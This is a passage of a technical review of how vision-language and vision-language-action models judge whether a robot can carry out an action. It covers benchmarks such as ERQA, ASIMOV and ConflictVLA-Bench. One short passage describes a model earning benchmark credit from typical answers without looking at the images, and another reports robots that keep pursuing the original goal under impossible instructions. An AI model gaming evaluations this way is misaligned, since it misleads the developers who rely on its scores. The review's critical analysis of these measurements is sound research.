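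If images corrected reporting bias, they should improve answers to questions about the colours of animals, fruit and vegetables, which photographs show directly. Even on these questions, the average gain was only 3.25 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 24 models on this test, at 69.04%. Models in 2026 are much stronger, so its overall gap to people is a poor guide to current ones. The differences between question types are more informative. On touch questions, the text-only Qwen2-72B was within four points of people, although there were only 100 such questions and the human figure comes from a few graduate students who answered a quarter of them. Claude did worst at imagining how shapes, written symbols and bodies look after they turn, fold or move, scoring 45% to 57% while people scored 89% to 93%. A robot also needs to judge space, and training on images had taught these models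 little about it that they could use without a picture.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 1,120 of their questions, using text alone. Its score on the remaining 280 rose from 58% to 79%, about nine times the average gain from images. Part of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the test. The trained model answered every question about colour terms correctly, although people agreed with the official answers only 66% of the time. Training on the same questions barely changed the scores of the smaller Qwen2 models, but the researchers used a lighter training method for those.

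### Why the pictures change so little

Singh and colleagues investigated why training on images improves performance on text so little. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked Qwen2.5, Mistral NeMo and the VLMs built on them to count the shapes of each kind. This is easy from the drawing but hard from the coordinates alone. The VLMs did well when given the drawing, but when given only the program they did about as badly as the text models, even with worked examples and a chance to reason step by step. Their activations on the program also contained no more information about the shapes than the text models' activations did.

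The usual training therefore taught these VLMs to use an image, but not to produce an internal substitute for one when it is missing. Singh and colleagues showed that this limit isn't inherent by training a copy of Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors that the original model produces when given the drawing. The copy then counted shapes better from the program, even when there were more shapes than in its training examples, and its training didn't include the correct counts.

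*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that goes the other way. On a text-only task of finding facts in a long list, such as who lives in which city, the text model Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% and its image-trained counterpart Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%. In a small model that the researchers trained themselves, training on images made the model look up items by what they were instead of by their place in the list. This could help a robot's planner find an object's weight in a list of thirty objects, but it doesn't teach the planner any of the weights.

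These two 2026 papers test models released in 2024 and 2025. Such comparisons may become harder because models trained on text and images together from the start, such as Google's Gemini, have no text-only predecessor.

### Evidence that images make models more like people

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable result in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took existing human ratings of how strongly people experience what 4,442 words stand for, through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body, and asked four models to rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images.

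The image-trained models' ratings were closer to people's, especially on dimensions related to vision. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with people's ratings for vision rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while the correlation for foot and leg actions rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Touch, which is associated with vision in people's ratings, also improved. How closely a dimension was tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but only 26% between the two Google models.

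GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in far more than image training, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of images than comparing two models that differ only in image training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of visual training. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which is a text-only model as far as is publicly known, performs comparably to GPT-4. If it is text-only, better training on text can produce a similar improvement.

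Their results and those of Yang and colleagues can both be right. Both groups found that image-trained models did somewhat better, and they disagree mainly about how much. They also gave the models different tasks. A model can learn from captions and photographs that a stockpot is something people see and handle, which is enough for a good rating. To pick the heavier of two pots, it needs their relative weights, and to predict whether a robot can lift one, it needs the actual weight.

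*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) gives a better idea of what kind of knowledge images add. It uses a psychology test of whether people picture what they read. For example, "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" implies that the eagle's wings are spread, while an eagle in its nest has them folded. Jones and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for each sentence was closer to its vector for the matching picture than to its vector for the mismatched one.

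ImageBind, a model from Meta built on a CLIP-type model, passed this test for shape and colour but failed it for orientation, apparent size and loudness. Three other CLIP-type models also passed for shape, but only the largest of them passed for colour. The differences were tiny, around 0.01 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

To see whether text alone was enough, Jones and colleagues tested how well models connected such sentences with plain statements like "The eagle's wings were outstretched". GPT-2 showed no sign of making the connection. ImageBind showed signs of it for shape, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The evidence that images were responsible is therefore suggestive at best.

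Jones and colleagues suggest that shape and colour stay much the same from any viewpoint, while orientation and apparent size change, and that matching captions to images rarely requires size. This is what one would expect from the contrastive loss. But a robot fitting a pot onto a shelf needs size and orientation at least as much as colour.

### What a picture of the scene settles

With a picture of the scene, the judge no longer has to rely on what pots are usually like. A clear photograph shows whether there is a pot on the stove, whether it has a lid and whether a kettle is in its place on the shelf. But it shows only the side that faces the camera, so a second kettle could be hidden behind the first.

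A single plain photograph is not enough to determine an object's size and distance. A pot 30 cm wide at a distance of 1 m fills the same part of the image as one 60 cm wide at 2 m. An object of known size next to the pot, a second viewpoint or a depth camera resolves the ambiguity. The judge can then compare the distance to the shelf with the arm's reach.

A photograph may not show how full a covered pot is, how slippery its handle is, or whether a shelf is screwed to the wall. Any of these hidden physical properties can make an action fail.

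The accuracy limit for judges without a picture extends easily to judges with one. Let $x$ be everything the judge receives, including the image, and let $q(x)$ be the share of scenes producing this input in which the action is feasible. The best possible accuracy is

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\big(q(x),\ 1-q(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. This is never lower than the limit without the picture. Suppose again that four pots in ten are light enough to lift, and that half the pots have no lid, so that the picture settles the matter for those. If four in ten of the covered pots are also light enough, the best accuracy rises from 60% to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 80\%$.

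A perfect judge could get this much from the picture, but real VLMs get less. Jones and colleagues also compared pictures directly with plain descriptions. ImageBind matched the right shape, colour and orientation to a picture but could not tell whether an object looked large or small from the viewer's position. In Singh and colleagues' counting task, the older VLM LLaVA was right only 6% of the time when given the drawing, slightly less often than when given the program.

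An image can also hurt a model's performance. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) reports that two older VLMs did poorly on common-sense questions when each question came with a generated picture, possibly because the models attended more to the picture than to the question. Current models read images much better, but the limit $A^*$ applies to them too.

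### Two closed boxes

Consider two closed boxes that look exactly alike. One weighs 0.5 kg and the other 6 kg, and the robot can lift 3 kg. The judge receives a photograph of one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one shown. Here $q(x) = 0.5$, so no judge working from the photograph alone can exceed 50% accuracy. If a judge answers "Yes" with probability $a$, it is right with probability

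$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,(1-a) = 0.5$$

whatever $a$ is. As with the pot of unknown weight, a larger model, more training or longer reasoning would not help.

The right output is a probability of 0.5. One can check this with the squared error, a common score for probabilities. If the judge states a probability $p$ that the robot can lift the box, its expected squared error is

$$0.5\,(1-p)^2 + 0.5\,p^2 = 0.25 + (p-0.5)^2$$

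which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. A judge that confidently says 0.9 has an expected error of 0.41 instead of 0.25.

A judge that estimates the weight first has to keep the whole range of possible weights, with their probabilities. Comparing a single estimate with the robot's limit would be a mistake. The average of the two weights is 3.25 kg, so the judge would output "No" every time. If the heavy box weighed 5 kg instead, the average would be 2.75 kg and the judge would output "Yes" every time, although the chance that the robot can lift the box would still be one half.

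Even the correct value of 0.5 is of limited use as a reward because it is the same for both boxes. The robot needs touch or a test push to tell them apart.

Real boxes, however, seldom look exactly alike, and appearance is often good evidence of mass and material. Steel looks different from foam, a heavy load makes cardboard sag, and many packages have their weight printed on them. The two-box example does not apply to judges that have such evidence, and it does not support some researchers' stronger claim that VLMs cannot encode physical properties at all.

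Suppose 80% of the heavy boxes sag visibly and only 10% of the light ones do. If the box in the photograph sags, the probability that the robot can lift it is $0.1/(0.1+0.8)$, or about 0.11. If it doesn't sag, the probability is $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 0.82. A judge that uses this evidence correctly is right 85% of the time.

The improvement in GPT-4's touch ratings is at best a hint that VLMs could use such evidence, and it doesn't show how far they do, because the model was rating words and was given no photographs.

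Evidence from appearance is also only as reliable as the link between looks and weight in the training data. If the warehouse switches to stiffer cardboard and the heavy boxes stop sagging, the judge will give nearly every box a probability of 0.82. Its accuracy will fall back to about 50%, and it will now be overconfident.

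## Models trained to answer questions about robot scenes

Web captions seldom describe what a robot managed to do, so training on them gives a VLM little practice at judging robot scenes. Embodied-reasoning models get that practice from further training, in which they answer questions about such scenes in text.

For the stockpot, a pointing question asks for the image coordinates of the left handle, and a spatial question asks whether the shelf is higher than the stove. A planning question asks what the arm should do first. The model may also be shown a recording and asked whether the pot ended up on the shelf. A separate program or a VLA moves the arm.

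Google discloses little about how it trains its Gemini Robotics-ER models ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). The model card for the newest one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists only the training data of Gemini 3.5 and "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks". NVIDIA has given much more detail about how it trained Cosmos-Reason1.

### The Cosmos-Reason1 recipe

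NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason1, released in 2025, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce worked answers to questions about videos of people, robots and cars. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that cannot process video, generated the reasoning in these answers from written descriptions of the clips. Cosmos-Reason1 therefore learned from reasoning based on the descriptions alone, and DeepSeek-R1 could fill gaps in them only with what usually happens.

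The second stage is reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Some of them need no human labels because the correct answer is known from how a program made the question. For example, the model may have to identify whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, or where a piece of a shuffled picture belongs.

For each question the model writes a group of answers. Answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it picks the right option and 0 otherwise (leaving aside a reward for correct formatting). Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

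$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

Only the chosen option counts, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound physical argument. The questions about whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards also test two different skills. If soup rises from a bowl into a ladle, a model can tell that the clip is reversed because this never happens, which is a judgment of plausibility. If an arm sets down an empty pot, the reversed clip shows an arm picking one up, which is just as ordinary, so the model has to notice small cues such as the pot settling after its release.

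NVIDIA found that existing VLMs did little better than chance at identifying the direction, and that reinforcement learning improved its own model. Training on these questions therefore gives models an ability that training on captions did not. But a model could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to predict whether a particular robot arm can lift a full pot.

### What developers ask these models

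The questions that developers use for training and testing fall into three groups:

- Scene questions ask what is there and where it is. Is there a lid on the pot?
- Outcome questions ask whether a finished attempt succeeded. Is the pot now on the shelf, upright and full?
- Feasibility questions ask whether a proposed action could succeed. Can this arm put the pot on the shelf?

The answer to a question about a scene or an outcome may be visible in the images, but answering a feasibility question requires predicting what would happen, and often knowing a physical property that the images don't show.

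*ABot-ER* (2026), which describes a 9-billion-parameter model, gives a good idea of what developers now want from such models. In its example task, a person lays out the sum 6 + 9 in dotted blocks, and a robot arm has to answer by placing two blocks that read 15. The model has to identify which block is on the left from the person's side of the table, count the dots, put the steps in order, and choose a grasp point and a free spot large enough for the next block. Afterwards it has to determine from the video frames whether the arm placed the block or dropped it.

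Counting dots tests whether the model understands the scene, and asking whether an object was placed or dropped tests whether it recognizes an outcome. Planning the steps and finding a free spot involve feasibility, since steps have preconditions and a block needs room. But none of these questions tests whether the arm can lift the blocks, which is rarely in doubt with toy blocks. *ABot-ER* sorts the model's work into five capabilities, none of which is judging whether the robot can carry out a proposed action.

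ABot-ER's developers revised its training data over six rounds. In each round they diagnosed the model's errors, added examples aimed at those errors, screened the new data for overlap with the tests and trained again. A single training run on the resulting data later matched the six-round model's average score across twelve benchmarks, with a fifth of the training. Revising the data this way looks like an efficient way to improve whatever the evaluation measures, but it will not improve feasibility judgments if the evaluation rarely tests them.

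### Judging finished attempts

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as a success detector. The model received an instruction and camera images and had to answer "success" or "failure".

In the offline tests, the model had no time limit for processing videos of various robots. The real-time tests ran it five times per second on recordings of real robots and penalized its delays. Each frame received the latest answer available at that moment, even if that answer was about an earlier frame.

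Suppose a rollout lasts 30 seconds, the pot reaches the shelf after 20, and the judge needs 3 seconds to answer. A judge that is always right about the frame it receives will still be wrong for 3 seconds after the pot arrives, so its accuracy is 90% in real time and 100% offline. The real-time score matters when a program uses the judge to decide when the robot should start the next step, but the offline score is the relevant one for a reward at the end of a rollout, because training can usually wait a few seconds.

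The team reports strong performance with one camera and with several. But accuracy alone is a limited guide to a judge's value as a reward. In the example, a judge that always answered "failure" would be right for 20 of the 30 seconds. Accuracy also gives no extra weight to false positives, which are more harmful than other errors in a reward.

The team also counted errors on real robots during eight multi-step tasks. Success-detection errors, such as ending a step too early or too late, caused failures in 4% of cases with ER 1.5 in charge and 6% with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team did not separately count false positives, where a step ended too early.

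More cameras can help. In one of the team's examples, a robot has to put a pack of biscuits on a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no single camera shows whether it has done so. For the successor, ER 1.6, Google DeepMind (2026) used different examples in the one-camera and multi-camera tests, so comparing the two scores would not show how much the extra cameras contributed.

For question answering and pointing, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives exact scores from September 2025, with every model allowed to reason before answering:

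| Test (score in %) | ER 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 54.8 | 47.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 benchmark | 72.2 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Min Video Pairs | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of 11 question-answering tests | 66.5 | 62.7 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Where2Place (pointing to a valid place to put something) | 59.0 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Average of 4 pointing tests | 52.6 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 30.8 |

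ER 1.5 was clearly the best at pointing, but GPT-5, which had no announced robotics specialisation, beat it on ten of the eleven question-answering tests. Google's overall score weights pointing and question answering equally, which puts ER 1.5 first with 59.6, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.7 and GPT-5 with 51.1. The question-answering half probably matters more for choosing a judge. General models have also become much better at robot tasks since then. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained policies on many robot benchmarks without any task-specific training. It is unclear how much embodied-reasoning training would still add to a model that strong.

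The newest model in Google's line is ER 2, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation. Google built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash and released it on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports how well the model follows a task as it unfolds. The model placed video frames in the correct one of five progress bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, 57.4% of the time. It found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

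The progress score beats other frontier models and is well above the 20% expected from random guessing, but it is low for a reward signal. If a policy were rewarded for reaching each new band, the judge would often give the reward too early or too late. The score also doesn't show whether wrong answers were one band off or four. Other groups have built models, such as RoboReward and SOLE-R1, to turn such judgments into rewards.

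Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 judges success from video instead of still images, which allows it to catch spills and slips. A final photograph could show the stockpot on the shelf even if half the soup had spilled. They report that ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models they compared on both success detection and ERQA. According to the model card, users should not rely on it for safety-critical work.

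### How much of the testing is about feasibility

Very little of it is, and developers seldom report that part separately.

| Test | Mainly asks about | Part about feasibility | Score on that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | scenes and movements | no category of its own | none |
| Cosmos-Reason1 benchmark | outcomes, next steps | one of three kinds of embodied question | none, only mixed scores |
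| Google's success-detection tests | outcomes | none | – |
| ER 2's progress and moment tests | attempts under way | none | – |
| Where2Place | free space | all of it, but only the geometry | 59.0% (ER 1.5) |
| ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints | a robot's stated limits | most of it | at least 30% violations for leading general models of 2025 |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | safe supervision of a robot | one part of several | none in the announcement |

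ERQA ("Embodied Reasoning Question Answering") comes from the first report on Google's robot models, *Gemini Robotics* (2025). It has 400 multiple-choice questions in categories such as spatial reasoning, trajectory reasoning and state estimation. Some ask for a prediction. For example, a question may show a gripper's path drawn over a photograph and ask where the object will end up. This tests geometry and assumes that the robot can follow the path while holding the object. An ERQA score of 59% therefore doesn't show how well a model judges feasibility.

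The Cosmos-Reason1 benchmark has three kinds of embodied question: whether a task is complete, what the "next plausible action" is, and whether an action towards a goal is possible. NVIDIA calls the last kind affordance, which is close to feasibility as defined here. But NVIDIA reports results by video dataset rather than by kind of question, and Google's table gives a single figure for the benchmark, so GPT-5's 79.4% mixes the kinds. The next-action questions are explicitly about plausibility, so a model can do well on them by knowing what people usually do next.

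Affordance questions are also hard to label from recordings. A recording of an arm opening a drawer shows that the arm can open it, but if the arm never tried, a "no" label depends on the annotator's judgment unless something visibly blocks the action. The RoboFail part of NVIDIA's benchmark includes some difficult cases of this kind, where an easily overlooked detail makes an action impossible. Reinforcement learning raised Cosmos-Reason1's scores on most parts of the benchmark, but not on RoboFail.

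ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints, part of a Google DeepMind safety benchmark, comes closest to the stockpot example. In the example in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the prompt states that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to the objects in a photograph that meet these limits. Since the prompt gives the robot's strength, the model only has to estimate weights and apply the rules.

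*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, relays the benchmark's main finding that no major frontier model kept its violation rate below 30% when it had to combine a robot's limits, physics and images. The general models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. This figure is second-hand and about a year out of date, but it is the most relevant one available. The Gemini Robotics Team reports that ER 1.5 respected such limits better after additional training to reason about safety, and Hansen and Xu report significant gains for ER 2 in following safety instructions.

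Google DeepMind has since added a direct test, ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). It measures, among other things, whether a model can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks a person for help when unsure. The announcement gives no score for either and refers to a separate safety report for details.

### Typical outcomes or this scene

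The main doubt about this training is that a model may learn to answer questions about robots from what usually happens rather than by predicting what will happen in the scene it is shown. One of ER 1.5's published answers contains both kinds of reasoning. The model had to point to everything in a photograph that a robot with a payload of 10 lb could pick up. It read "5LBS" on two dumbbells and concluded that the robot could lift them, but it accepted some resistance bands because such bands "typically weigh very little" and rejected the furniture as clearly too heavy.

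The label is evidence from this scene, but the weight of the bands is general knowledge. Relying on general knowledge is reasonable for resistance bands, which vary little, but it is not enough for a covered stockpot, which may weigh 2 kg or 10 kg.

A model can use general knowledge to get credit on a benchmark without looking at the images, by giving the answer that is most often correct for each question. For example, if robots succeed in 80% of the test clips that show them closing a drawer, a model that always answers "success" gets 80% on those clips. A developer who reports 80% without reporting the accuracy possible without the images has not shown that the model uses the clips.

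Min Video Pairs, one of the tests in Google's table, provides some evidence against this doubt. It uses pairs of nearly identical videos with the same question and opposite answers. A model that ignores the videos would give the same answer to both, which lowers $B$ to 50%, or to zero if a model has to get both right to score. ER 1.5 scored 72.5% and GPT-5 scored 77.0%, well above either level, so these models do use what is in the video. But the videos show real events, so the test measures perception more than feasibility.

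Letting ER 1.5 reason before it answers raised its score from 47.0% to 54.8% on ERQA and from 57.7% to 79.3% on RoboSpatial's questions about spatial relations. The Gemini Robotics Team takes this as a sign that embodied reasoning improves with more computation. The gains are weak evidence on whether the model relies on the image or on general knowledge, because the extra reasoning steps can draw on both. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, reasoning lowered the score from 65.2% to 57.8%.

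Results from real robots carry more weight, because a plan based on the wrong idea of the scene tends to fail there. In the eight multi-step tasks, the Gemini Robotics Team used the same VLA to move the robots and changed only the model that gave it instructions:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash in charge | ER 1.5 in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
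| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |

ER 1.5 made far fewer planning errors, and being better at multiple-choice questions seems unlikely to explain this on its own. But the team counted every wrong plan or instruction as an error, including feasible ones that did not serve the goal. The tasks included sorting rubbish, packing a suitcase and picking out food for someone with a nut allergy. The objects were mostly light, and the difficulty was largely in knowing what belonged where, so a good knowledge of typical situations would have helped.

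A stronger test would use paired scenes to measure feasibility, as others have used paired videos. Researchers would photograph pairs of scenes that differ in one visible detail, such as the reading on a scale under the pot. They would ask the judge for the probability of success in each scene, then have the robot attempt both several times. A judge that ignored the detail would score 50%. The robot's results would supply the labels, including the "no" answers that ordinary recordings cannot provide. None of the benchmarks above does this. PhysVLM, a model that receives a map of the arm's reach along with the image, addresses one part of the problem, whether the arm can get to an object.

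## Models trained to output robot actions

VLAs learn to some extent what a robot can do from recordings of robots at work. They learn this mostly as patterns of movement, because the usual training never requires them to judge whether an action is feasible.

### Copying demonstrations

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, set the pattern for most later VLAs. The researchers trained versions of two existing VLMs, with up to 55 billion parameters, to also answer questions about what action a robot should take to carry out an instruction. The model receives a camera image and the instruction, and answers with a string of eight integers. Six specify how far the hand should move and turn, one sets the gripper, and one can end the episode. Each movement has 256 possible values, so the model can write an action in tokens, as it would write a sentence.

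The correct answers come from demonstrations, which 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. For a model of this kind, the standard imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,\ell,a)\in D}\ \sum_{k=1}^{8} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid o, \ell, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrated steps, $o$ is the image, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_k$ is the $k$-th integer of the demonstrated action. The inner sum has the same form as the plausibility score $\mathrm{Pl}_\theta$, with integers in place of words. A VLA's probability for an action therefore measures how typical the action is of what demonstrators did in similar scenes.

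Many newer VLAs, such as π0, use flow matching to output continuous movements. Developers mix a demonstrated action with random noise and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, so the network still learns to imitate the demonstrator.

Demonstrators normally record tasks that the robot can do. A 9.5 kg stockpot is too heavy for a Franka arm to lift onto a shelf, so nobody can record the arm doing it, and the training loss has no term for that situation. The policy's behaviour then depends on how it generalises from similar recordings. If those show empty pots, it will probably reach for the handles and pull.

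Adding a yes/no output for "Can this be done?" would not help if the training data stayed the same. Every label would be "yes", so the model could reduce the loss $-\log \hat p$ to zero by outputting $\hat p = 1$ for every input.

The command that ends the episode is the closest thing to a judgment in RT-2. The policy should give it when it has succeeded, and there is no command for giving up. During robot tasks, Brohan and colleagues restrict the output to action tokens, so the model could not reply "too heavy" even if that were its most probable answer. It can still answer ordinary questions about images in words, because they kept web data in the training mix, but a correct answer need not affect how the model moves the arm.

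### Why success rates do not settle the matter

VLAs have become much better at benchmarks since RT-2, and developers often take this as a sign that knowledge from the web helps robots act in the physical world. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, reply that nobody has tested this properly. In slightly simplified notation, they write a policy as

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid z_s, z_p)$$

The semantic part $z_s$ is what the backbone (the pretrained VLM inside the VLA) extracts from the image and the instruction, such as which objects are there, where they are and what the goal is. The physical part $z_p$ covers properties such as mass, friction and contact geometry. According to Chen and colleagues, research on VLAs rests on the unstated assumption that

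$$\pi(a \mid z_s, z_p) \approx \pi(a \mid z_s)$$

so that the semantic part is enough for choosing actions. With a covered stockpot it is not. The objects, the instruction and the goal are the same whether the pot is empty or full, but the full one needs a stronger arm.

Chen and colleagues give three reasons why success rates cannot test the assumption. The first is that they don't show why a robot succeeded or failed. A robot may succeed because it understood the instruction, because it handles weight and contact well, or simply because the test resembles its training.

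Their second reason is that success with a new object could come from the web data, the robot data or both. Developers call an object new if it is missing from the robot demonstrations, even though the VLM's web training data may include thousands of pictures of it.

Finally, the usual benchmarks contain only tasks that the robot can do, so they cannot show whether robot training has preserved or erased any ability the VLM had to judge feasibility. This is the most important of the three for anyone who wants to use a VLA as a judge. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much can be lost. When given a mathematical problem that the VLM Qwen3-VL could solve, a standard VLA trained from that model began sensibly and then produced repetitive gibberish.

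### The claim that scale cannot help

Chen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the backbone cannot encode $z_p$, "regardless of model scale or data volume". They argue that physical properties become apparent only through interaction and that a VLM's training data contain no results of interaction.

Part of this is true by definition, because $z_p$ is defined as properties that static images and text do not reveal. How much static images and text reveal about an object's mass or friction is an empirical question.

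The premise about the training data is too strong, because people often write about how actions turned out, for example that a shelf gave way or that a pot was too heavy for one hand. Shops list weights next to photographs, and pictures show spilled soup and dented cars. These records are patchy and second-hand, but text models' rankings of ways to smash a pumpkin and their answers about weight and hardness suggest that they learn from them.

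What a model can learn about mass $m$ from an image $x$ follows from a standard identity:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[m\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m\mid x)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance in mass explained by appearance, and the second is the variance among objects that look the same. Suppose half the pots in a kitchen are saucepans that weigh 1 kg, and the other half are covered stockpots that are equally likely to weigh 2 kg or 10 kg. The total variance is 14.25 kg², of which appearance accounts for 6.25 kg², or 44%. More data and a larger model can help a VLM learn to predict that 44%.

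As with the two closed boxes, no model can get the rest from the image, even one trained on a million robot lifts, so the limit is not specific to training on web data. Other inputs can help. Some VLAs already receive the robot's own state, which may reflect a heavy load once the arm starts to lift.

Chen and colleagues' own examples also fit badly with the strong claim. They cite SayCan and other systems as evidence that pretrained models can judge feasibility, which would be surprising if the backbone encoded nothing physical. But SayCan is a poor example because its feasibility estimates come from value functions trained on robot attempts.

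Their criticism of success rates holds up well and does not depend on the strong claim. They propose keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed while varying physical conditions such as surface or dynamics. They also suggest asking for "the heavier cup" when the cups look alike, and scoring separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it handled it properly.

### Giving VLAs impossible instructions

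*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, September 2026) provides impossible instructions, which Chen and colleagues found missing from benchmarks. It starts with the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and changes the instructions but not the scenes.

The 1,413 changed instructions are of four kinds. Some contradict themselves, some name an absent object, and some refer to a spatial relation that doesn't hold. The rest, the physical ones, require an impossible action with objects that are present. As an invented example, "put the pot on the stove" might become "put the stove in the pot". Hou and colleagues used each instruction with and without an extra prompt telling the model to check it first, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks, and ran eight VLAs on every task from five starting states.

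Each of these runs has a matching run in which the same model starts from the same state but receives the original, valid instruction. The comparison helps show whether a robot that fails with the changed instruction stopped trying or was unable to do the original task anyway.

One measure is how often the robot completes the original goal although the instruction no longer asks for it. Another is how far it still approaches the original target:

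$$\mathrm{TAR} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{A^-}{A^+}\right)$$

Here $A^+$ is how much closer the gripper gets to the target in the valid run, and $A^-$ is the same measure for the conflict run. If the gripper gets 30 cm closer in the valid run and 24 cm closer in the conflict run, the target approach ratio is 80%. Hou and colleagues also measure the reduction in the robot's movements in the conflict run, which would be close to 100% if the robot stood still.

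For physically impossible instructions without the extra prompt, the results were:

| Model | Completed the task when valid | Completed the original goal anyway | Target approach ratio | Reduction in movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.0% | 16.5% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.5% | 68.0% | 86.3% | 5.8% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 49.4% | 81.5% | 8.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 20.8% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
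| π0.5 | 96.2% | 59.0% | 77.2% | 9.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 81.5% | 12.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 98.9% | 55.2% | 81.0% | 16.8% |
| UniVLA | 87.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% | 8.1% |

Physically impossible instructions lowered completion of the original goal by 45 points on average, from about 92% to 47%. That is the largest drop for any kind of conflict; self-contradictory instructions lowered it by about 21 points. The larger drop alone doesn't show that the models detect physical impossibility best, because a model that detected it should stop, and these models kept moving nearly as much as before and went most of the way to the original target.

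Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence": the robot does not complete the original task but still acts as if it were pursuing it. They checked for it in runs of all four kinds where the model had succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the changed one. In these failures, each model's mean target approach ratio was between 59% and 74%. The ratio was 90% or more in about a quarter of each model's failures but much lower in others, so the label does not fit every failure.

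They also found that the gripper's path over the first 20 actions stayed similar to its path in the valid run, with mean scores above 0.65 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both runs start from the same position and the paths have little time to separate, and a score of 0.65 on Hou and colleagues' scale corresponds to an average gap of about 4 cm. A run with an unrelated but valid instruction in the same scene would show how much similarity to expect by default. The target approach ratio needs the same comparison, because reaching for anything on a small table may bring the gripper closer to the original target.

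Asking the models to check the instruction and hold back if it was invalid had mixed effects. Four of the eight approached the target less, and four reduced their movements more, but no model changed in the intended direction on every behavioural measure. With π0-FAST, completion of the original goal fell by 20.8 points after invalid instructions, but success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. With OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models' behaviour in general.

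This is not surprising if the demonstrations were paired with short commands, as RT-2's were. A request to check a command's premises would then be unfamiliar to the policy, and its training would include no demonstrations of keeping still in response.

### Misjudged physics or ignored words

If a robot is told to put the stove in the pot and instead puts the pot on the stove, its action is feasible but does not follow the instruction. A high score for completing the original goal may therefore mean that the instruction had little effect on the model's actions, in which case the score does not measure the model's understanding of physics.

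Lian and colleagues trained one VLA normally and another with the instructions hidden, then tested both on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The normal model succeeded in 47.8% of attempts and the one without instructions in 44.6%.

They explain this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that instruction $\ell$ and action $a$ share once the scene $v$ is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the scene. If 99% of the recordings that show a certain cabinet have the instruction "open the cabinet" and the rest share one other instruction, the uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, so the model has almost nothing to gain from reading the instruction.

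LIBERO, on which ConflictVLA-Bench is built, has the same weakness in three of its four parts:

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
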